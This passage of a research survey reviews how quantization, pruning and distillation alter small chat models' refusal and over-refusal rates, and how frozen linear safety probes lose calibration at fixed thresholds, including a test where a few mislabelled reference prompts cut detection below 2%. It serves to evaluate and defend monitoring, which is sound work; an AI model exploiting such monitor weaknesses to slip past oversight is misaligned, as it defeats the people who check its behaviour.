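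The models vary widely around the average. The next table gives the change in points from 16 to 4 bits, measured with the corrected detector for harmful prompts and WildGuard for harmless ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with a changed outcome | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0* | 4.4% | not significant |
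| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8* | 11.0% | −7.2* |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | 5.2% | +22.4* |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2* | 17.7% | not significant |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | 2.7% | not significant |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.8% | +5.2* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | 0.8% | −15.2* |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5* | 28.1% | not significant |

The two Qwen models show why both rates matter. Their refusal rates on harmful prompts changed by no more than a point, so both would have passed a test on AdvBench alone. On harmless prompts, the smaller model's refusal rate rose 22 points and the larger model's fell 15. Across the eight models, such increases and decreases largely cancelled out, so average over-refusal went only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

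The larger Qwen model refused 99.8% of AdvBench prompts before compression. These prompts are so blatantly harmful that a model could become less cautious overall and still refuse them, while refusing fewer harmless prompts. Less obvious harmful requests might have revealed the change. After compression, SmolLM2-360M refused fewer harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, which is consistent with an overall drop in caution.

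### 8-bit answers depend on the batch

In the pooled figures, 8-bit quantization appears to have a mild effect and even to make models slightly more cautious, but individual answers were less stable. Serving software usually processes prompts in batches, and Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8() the answer to one prompt can depend on the other prompts in its batch.

One experiment ran the AdvBench prompts through SmolLM2-1.7B in two different orders, in batches of eight. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical in both orders, and one reply switched between refusal and non-refusal. At 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 switched. For Gemma-3-1B, 7 replies switched at 16 bits and 50 at 8 bits. Switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the measured effect of compression on the refusal rate was similar in both orders. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate was 9.2 percentage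 points higher at 8 bits than at 16 in one order and 10.0 points higher in the other.

This dependence on the batch comes from rounding activations. A computer adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the batch, and changing the order changes the last digits of the sum. At 16 bits this rarely matters. At 8 bits the tiny difference can push an activation to the next allowed level, and the change then carries through the rest of the model. When the team kept activations at 16 bits, the dependence disappeared in every model they tested. It was also small with NF4, which leaves activations unrounded. Rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of answers to a multiple-choice test with NF4, compared with 0.8% to 6.4% with LLM.int8(). In two of six models, rearranging the batch under LLM.int8() changed more answers than quantization itself had.

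Repeating a run with identical batches changed nothing, so a team that repeats a run to measure noise would miss the problem. To detect it, the team also has to shuffle the prompts or run them one at a time. In a live service, the batch depends on who else is using it at that moment, so the model could refuse a borderline request one minute and answer it the next. Abbas and colleagues tested only one 8-bit method, but other methods that round activations could behave the same way.

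### Quality scores miss lost refusals

Teams often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar examined this shortcut using 51 combinations of model and number format. The combinations covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, each in up to seven GGUF versions (GGUF is a file format popular for running models locally), plus eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar scored each version's output for coherence and similarity to reference answers, and separately measured refusals, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

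A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by at most 2 points and refusal fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met that definition, and a tenth came close.

| Format | Models | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by an AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 8 bits (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, about 6 bits (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, about 5 bits (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
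| GGUF, about 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, about 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, about 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ. Its refusals fell by 68 points while its similarity to the reference answers rose by 8.5. Rounding seldom improves a model that much, so something else may also have differed, such as the prompt template or the serving software. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. By the judge's count, the largest change for GPTQ was 51 points, and the Q3_K_S case would not have reached the 10-point cutoff.

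Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairs in all, to see whether the two rose and fell together as each model was compressed further. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. With only six models, two unrelated measures would split this way 31 times out of 32. The finding is therefore good evidence that quality doesn't reliably track safety, but it doesn't show that improving quality reduces safety.

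The damaged models tended to lose their stock refusal openings and begin in more varied ways. A screen based on these openings flagged all ten suspicious combinations and cleared 23 of the other 35 compressed versions, though Kadadekar tuned it on the same data. Measurements inside the models were less useful because the activation direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every quantized version tested, even where refusals collapsed. This stability is one reason a probe may still detect harm after refusals weaken.

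Quantizing the cache can do similar damage. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The refusal rate can rise even when a model stops refusing some harmful prompts. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful prompts before compression and 76.6% with a 3-bit cache, but the compressed model complied with 12% of the prompts that the original had refused, about 25 of them.

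Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16 bits with their 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. They call 8 bits safe for every model. At that precision, accuracy on the medical exams never fell by more than 1.9% of its original value, and refusals of harmful medical requests also held up. The one worrying 8-bit result was a 9.4% drop for Qwen2.5-7B on emergency conversations, but that test had only 19 conversations.

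Compression to 4 bits affected refusal differently across models. Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its accuracy on a broad medical exam, but its refusal rate on 450 harmful requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals. Meditron-7B's rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly. Twagirayezu and Mitra report these changes relative to the starting rate, so Qwen's drop of 6.6 percentage points appears as 17.8%. They counted refusals by keyword, so some of the change could be detector error, and they tested refusal only on harmful requests, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. The choice of model affected refusal more than the number of bits did, with rates ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% before compression.

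### Removing layers

Pruning whole layers does more visible damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka and colleagues removed 2 to 7 layers from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed their inputs the least. They tested refusal on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. An ordinary quality check would have flagged the pruned models, because they also lost almost all of their ability to do mathematics and call software tools.

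It is harder to say what happens after the short retraining that repairs a pruned model. Dhoka and colleagues retrained on examples written by the unpruned model, taken from six pools of data. One pool taught refusal and mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. They compared several ways of dividing a million training tokens among the pools, and the choice had a large effect on both rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two figures marked "about" are derived from the study's other numbers.

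| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Equal share for every pool | about 99% | 59% | 70% |
| More data for whatever pruning damaged most | about 68% | 9% | 80% |
| No data from the refusal pool | 50% | 6% | 72% |

The balanced score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The unpruned model and the version retrained without refusal data have nearly the same score, yet the unpruned model answers 3 of 100 unsafe prompts and the retrained one answers 50. The equal division restored the original's strong refusals but also its tendency to refuse harmless questions, which remained after more than four times as much training. Similarly, with SmolLM2-1.7B, one recipe gave 75% and 21%, while another gave 43% and 8%.

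Some users may well prefer the third row, since an assistant that refuses half of all innocent questions that sound alarming is not very useful. But someone has to choose that tradeoff deliberately. The study counted refusals and did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so the increase in actual harm could be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Distilled students

The student in distillation is often a small chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Training it to imitate a larger model on harmless tasks can weaken those refusals, as Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They distilled three students, each from a larger model of the same family, on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They formatted the training text either with the special markers that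 separate chat turns or as plain text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Student and test | Before | After distillation, plain text | After distillation, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
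| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind. The team also trained the same students without a teacher, using the same instructions in chat format. Gemma then reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen 31.9% on HarmBench, about as bad as with distillation. Llama was the exception, at 22.5% on HarmBench without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

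Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their figures for Llama only partly support this. On HarmBench, harmful requests succeeded 39.8% of the time when student and teacher both used the chat format and 29.8% when neither did, but only 11% to 13% when just one of them did. They didn't test harmless requests, so their results don't show whether the students also refused fewer of those.

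A student can also learn over-refusal from its teacher. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes a Gemma 3 student that refused 10% of harmless requests while its teacher refused 32%, so imitating the teacher perfectly would have tripled the student's over-refusals. With a different prompt template, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. Before distilling, a team can check which model over-refuses more by running both on the same harmless requests in the template it plans to use.

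Distillation can reduce refusals without making a model more harmful. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from. Two measures of refusal fell, by 1.3% and 4.9%, but the rate of harmful responses also fell, by 2.5%. Refusals in models distilled from R1 may still be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that one such model's decision whether to refuse depended, on some prompts, on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas the decision developed gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper suggests that distilled models may learn to copy the form of deliberation without its full function, though the models it compared differ in many other ways.

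### Why the studies disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that standard quantization had little effect on safety. They tested nine models, and 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower in seven. The clear loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found instead that all four quantization methods they tried made Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B less safe, and they proposed a repair. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports that Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions of four models and found that no method was consistently the safest.

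Part of the gap comes from sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 0.3% of the time before quantization and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. But they measured the second figure at a high temperature, where attacks on the unquantized model succeeded 29.8% of the time. At the same temperature, the increase after quantization is 12.6 points, and the temperature change accounts for most of the rest.

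*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found more harmful answers at a higher temperature in Llama-based models but no clear effect in Mistral-based ones. Temperature can also change individual decisions without moving the average much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four uncompressed models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some settings and an answer under others. If the deployed model samples its answers, one reply per prompt isn't enough to judge a compressed version.

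Chen and colleagues' other three methods all adjust the model on sample data, and this retraining probably explains much of the damage they found. With harmless samples, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 16.9% to 42.3% of the time at 4 bits and 15.1% to 41.7% at 8 bits. If rounding were the main cause, 8 bits should have done much less damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also attributes the loss of safety mainly to new training data rather than to the quantization that often accompanies fine-tuning. Prasad and Pal used only methods that don't retrain the model.

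Model size only partly explains how much refusal a model loses. In Kadadekar's tests with AWQ and GPTQ, refusal fell by more than 60 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and by a little over 20 in the 3-billion version. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also ranks size above quantization as an influence on safety. But among the eight small models, the largest, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost the most. The result for SmolLM3-3B suggests that how firmly a model refuses at the start may matter more than size.

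The choice of quantizer affects refusal even when the number of bits stays the same. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate on AdvBench prompts fell by 0.4 points with NF4 in a study by Abbas and colleagues, and by 62 points with AWQ in a study by Kadadekar. Differences between the two studies' set-ups could account for some of that gap. Kaya compared quantizers within a single study, on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The default 4-bit format of Apple's MLX software reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak by 5.7 points, so the model had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. AWQ, at the same number of bits, didn't significantly change the model's compliance, and neither did Q4_K_M.

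The same default format had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B, but only when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it. In that case, harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an AI judge. Kaya's own labels also showed a rise, but it was about three times as large, at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. The two sets of labels differed mostly on replies cut off by the 128-token limit, because the judge required harmful content while Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

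To find out why the shifts went in opposite directions, Kaya isolated the rounding errors by subtracting the original weights from the quantized ones. Kaya then built versions of each model in which these errors were shuffled, replaced with random noise of equal size, or reversed. If any disturbance of that size had the same effect, the direction of the shift would be a property of the model rather than of the particular errors. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in points.

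| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled errors and random noise, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one quantized version to the next. The evidence is less clear for Llama, where the shuffled errors alone produced nearly half of the real shift. This dependence would explain how careful studies of the same model can disagree about whether 4-bit quantization is safe. A quality check can also miss the shift. When Kaya applied only half of each rounding error to Llama, the model predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, but its compliance with the jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

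## What happens to monitors that watch for misbehaviour

When a team compresses a chat model but keeps its old probe and threshold, the probe reads slightly different activations. There is good evidence that the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. There is much less evidence on how often it misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones at the old threshold, and most of that evidence comes from updates other than compression.

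### Quantization barely changes the ranking

Duan published the largest test in June 2026. Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then froze the probes and ran them on up to twelve altered versions of each model. Counting six layers and five training runs separately, this gave 2,520 results, 840 of them from versions that were only quantized. The other versions were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

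| Change to the model | Results | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant (weights and activations) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
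| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 quantization results lost 0.05 or more. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is not. QLoRA did the most damage, but most of it also occurred with plain LoRA, which uses no quantization. Some of the ten-point gap between the two may be due to the training data, because the QLoRA results come only from safety training, while the LoRA results also include privacy and general training.

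The size of the drop also depended on the type of probe. Across all twelve changes, 57% of the results for the personal-information probe showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% for the probe that detects requests a model should refuse. A deployer with several probes on one model therefore can't check one and assume the others are fine.

Duan measured how much harm each probe catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, setting a new threshold for every version of the model, but did not measure the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. This measure also pools quantization with fine-tuning. For the harmfulness probe, the median AUROC loss over all changes was 0.024, while the share of harm caught at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points. The latter figure is imprecise because each test set had at most 150 harmless items, so 1% is at most one or two items.

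Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of this test on two sizes of Qwen2.5, using XSTest prompts. They compared ordinary probes, which read a prompt's activations directly, with "anchored" probes, which read how similar those activations are to those of a fixed set of reference prompts. The table gives the change in AUROC after quantization, in points.

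| Model and format | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, six layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, INT8 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, INT8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The 7B results match Duan's. Ordinary probes on the 3B model lost roughly ten times as much, which suggests that Duan's medians may be too optimistic for small models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Anchoring explains about half of the improvement on the 3B model. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time still lost 1.7 points, so the rest of the improvement came from combining layers.

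These update tests also report only AUROC. When Bakker and Louizos moved anchored probes between unrelated models, detection at a strict threshold fell more than AUROC did. In one safety test, AUROC fell from 99.8 to 89.0, while the share of positive items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

### A fixed threshold can fail while the ranking holds

In November 2026, Shire and Kim measured what Duan had left out. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version, keeping the same probe and threshold. The updates were public releases and post-training steps, not compression. In the first phase, most updates went from a base model, which only continues text, to the chat model built from it. In the second, nearly all started from models that already had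 chat training.

The study has 18 main results, nine from each phase. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, fell to half or less in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows seven of the 18 results.

| Update | False-alarm rate, multiplied by | Harm caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
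| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one post-training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

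In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is slightly larger than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts. The probe also caught twice as much harm, as would happen if most scores had simply moved up.

The failure in the last row is more dangerous because a deployer who judged the probe by user complaints would think it had improved. The probe caught half as much harm as before, while its false alarms fell from about one harmless prompt in 100 to one in 2,000. That release also changed how the model encodes word positions and how much of the preceding text it uses, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

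Eight of the nine results in the first phase exceeded the limits, compared with three of nine in the second. Shire and Kim caution that this does not prove base-to-chat updates are worse, because the phases also differ in how prompts are fed to the model. Setting thresholds for 5% false alarms reduced the number of cases in which the false-alarm rate doubled, from ten of 18 to five.

Counting false alarms on ordinary prompts can also miss a larger increase on difficult ones. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on ordinary harmless prompts and 2.18 on XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound unsafe.

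### Why the mean and spread explain most of the change

A linear probe's score is $s = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. If a change to the model adds the same shift $\delta$ to the activations of every prompt, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = s + w \cdot \delta$$

so every score moves by the same amount. How much depends on direction as well as size. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random shift is almost at right angles to $w$ and moves the scores only about 1.2% as far, on average, as a shift of the same size along $w$. A large enough shift still matters.

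Shire and Kim tested whether the average and spread of the scores are enough to explain the change in false alarms. For each harmless prompt, their two-moment model takes the old score $s$ and predicts the new one as

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same after it. They recorded their predictions before any scores existed for the second phase. In 63 combinations of update and layer, the model matched the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. A version that used only the change in the mean managed 73%.

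Many of those 63 cases are easy because the false-alarm rate hardly moved. In the 22 where it moved more, the full model succeeded in 77% and the mean-only version in 41%, so the spread matters. The model also uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

The same idea gives a check that needs no labelled harmful prompts. The deployer keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold $T$, runs them through the new model, and compares two areas under the bell curve:

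$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\left((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1 - \Phi\left((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

$G$ estimates the factor by which the false-alarm rate has changed, and the check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose harmless scores originally had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a threshold of 2.326. If the new mean is 0.5 and the new standard deviation is 1.2, the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, so $G$ is 6.4. If only the mean had changed, $G$ would be 3.4.

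Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. The AUROC rule flags a combination if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, as in Duan's study. A combination counts as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
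| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain, so a deployer with a thousand stored prompts can just count. Neither method can measure misses directly, because both use only harmless prompts.

### Which repairs worked

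The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using harmless prompts scored by the new model. In the nine first-phase cases, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. The detection rates of 35% to 72% mentioned earlier are close to the probes' rates before the updates, which were 37% to 71%. Only the Mistral base-to-chat update clearly reduced detection, from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. Shire and Kim did not test this repair on the update that halved detection. AUROC barely changed in that case, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the loss.

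The repair depends on reference prompts being correctly labelled as harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with the ten highest-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. This was a worst-case test of how much a few wrong labels could weaken the probe.

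The prompts used to re-set the threshold also have to resemble the ones that set it originally. *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim summarise, likewise found that post-training preserved rankings but shifted thresholds. In that study, re-setting the threshold worked only when the new harmless prompts came from the same population as the old ones.

Repairs that use live traffic did worse. One keeps the flagged share of traffic constant. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, they took up more of that share and pushed the threshold up, so detection fell to between 20% and 32%. Another repair recalculates the average and spread of each activation, which the probe uses to put its inputs on a common scale. It worked reasonably well on a set that was half harmful, like the probe's training data. On traffic that was 99% harmless, it raised false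 alarms to between 5 and 24 times the target, probably because the new average sits closer to the harmless prompts, which makes everything else look more harmful.

Duan also tried a more elaborate repair called realignment, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts new activations back into old ones. Duan counted a result as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. By that standard, it repaired all 111 of the fine-tuning results that needed it. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the matrix and found that AUROC held but the false-alarm rate could still miss its target, so a team that realigns a probe still has to check its threshold. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests with the first method and in 13 of 27 with the second.

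### How much of this applies to compression

The updates Shire and Kim studied all involved further training or a new release, so applying their results to quantization or pruning is an inference. The algebra supports it, because the result doesn't depend on why the activations moved. Compression that shifts the average score by half a standard deviation has the same effect on false alarms as fine-tuning that causes the same shift.

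The size of the shift is much less certain. Duan's results suggest that quantization disturbs activations less than fine-tuning does, but small changes in AUROC don't guarantee small changes at the threshold. Across Shire and Kim's 156 combinations, the two were only weakly related, and the uncertainty interval included no relation. Very small numerical changes, far smaller than those from rounding weights to 4 bits, appear harmless. When Shire and Kim ran an identical model on two types of graphics chip, the activations differed slightly at almost every layer, but the false-alarm rate changed by no more than 0.3%.

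The closest direct evidence comes from *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026. According to Shire and Kim, it found that after 2:4 pruning, a frozen probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts and missed more harmful ones. The probe failed open, the opposite of what usually happened in Shire and Kim's own tests. Subtracting the pruned model's average activations, without changing the probe's weights, restored most of the lost detection on the main layers tested. This suggests much of the damage was a uniform shift, which a lower threshold could also correct. Shire and Kim's summary gives no figures, so the size of the drop is unclear.

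Compression that includes retraining is closer to what Shire and Kim studied, and the training data may then matter more than the rounding. They fine-tuned one Mistral model on three kinds of data. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Further training made neither rate worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large, and developers often use safety data to repair pruned or distilled models.

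*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a frozen probe on 138 fine-tuned models. When the probe read the last token of the user's request, its AUROC stayed at 0.9987 or higher, and its accuracy at the original threshold never fell below 97.7%. But at the last token of the chat template, which comes after the request, the models that had become less likely to refuse kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. High accuracy can also hide an increase in false alarms. If half of the test requests were harmless, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6% at 97.7% accuracy.

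### Probes on distilled models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models are the same size as their base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results show the effect of training on DeepSeek-R1's text, not of reducing model size.

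AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.042 on a second set, OR-Bench. Tsatsos concludes that auditors can reuse such probes, but false alarms increased. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. Since the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, their scores had probably risen overall, in which case they also caught more harm. Tsatsos used the default threshold, at which the probe judges harm and no harm equally likely, and did not tune it for a low false-alarm rate, so even the base models' rates were too high for most services.

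Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either, even on the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Distillation rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations by 30 to 35 degrees, but a rotation of this size has little effect on AUROC. If scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 means that their averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart. A 30-degree rotation would multiply that distance by the cosine of the angle, reducing it to 1.57 and AUROC to 0.87. The share of harm caught at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall more, from 30% to 22%. The real probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicts, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

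The angle between an internal direction before and after compression is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and a small angle doesn't prove that the model is safe. Studies of quantization sometimes conclude that a direction survived because its cosine similarity with the original is close to 1. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that researchers estimate these directions from a limited number of prompts, so the typical similarity between two estimates of the same direction depends on the sample. One study reported a cosine of 0.996 for the refusal direction after quantization, or an angle of about 5 degrees. Readers can't tell whether that is impressive without knowing how many prompts the study used to estimate the direction. The study also didn't report how often attacks on the quantized model succeeded.

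Varshney also tested thresholds on constructed scores, as Shire and Kim describe. Choosing a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift, but less than half of that lost when the difference between the classes shrank. It therefore helps to know which of the two has happened before resetting a threshold, and the deployer needs scores for harmful prompts as well as harmless ones to find out.

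Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a drift of about one degree reduced safety classifiers' AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while their average confidence fell by only 14%. The researchers created the drift artificially by disturbing the classifiers' inputs. This is a useful stress test because it shows that confidence scores may not reveal a broken classifier. It may be a poor guide to the effects of compression, though, because Tsatsos's probes kept working after real rotations thirty times as large.

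### When the probe works but the model no longer refuses

A probe that still ranks prompts well after compression is little help in predicting how the compressed model will answer them. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* warns that a probe can keep its AUROC on a model that no longer refuses. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found an extreme example among deliberately altered models. In one "uncensored" version of Llama, harmful and harmless prompts stayed more than five standard deviations apart, yet the model complied with 97% of harmful requests in a small test.

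This can help a deployer, because the probe may still catch requests that the weakened model would answer. It is less clear how much protection the probe adds. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that internal monitors did no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate, though it doesn't deal with compression.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a model has become worse at recognising dangerous requests or at refusing them. Just before the model starts to answer, the method estimates the 100 words the model is most ready to say at each layer and counts how many concern danger or refusal. It compares the counts for 313 forbidden requests with those for harmless requests that sound alarming. A separate model grades the answers. If the counts still differ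 between the two groups but the answers have become harmful, the model recognises the danger and complies anyway. If the counts no longer differ, recognition has weakened, and a probe on the same activations may also become less accurate.

The team applied this to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and reported that the formats had substantively different effects. The main measure is a rank statistic like AUROC, so it too would miss a uniform shift in scores.

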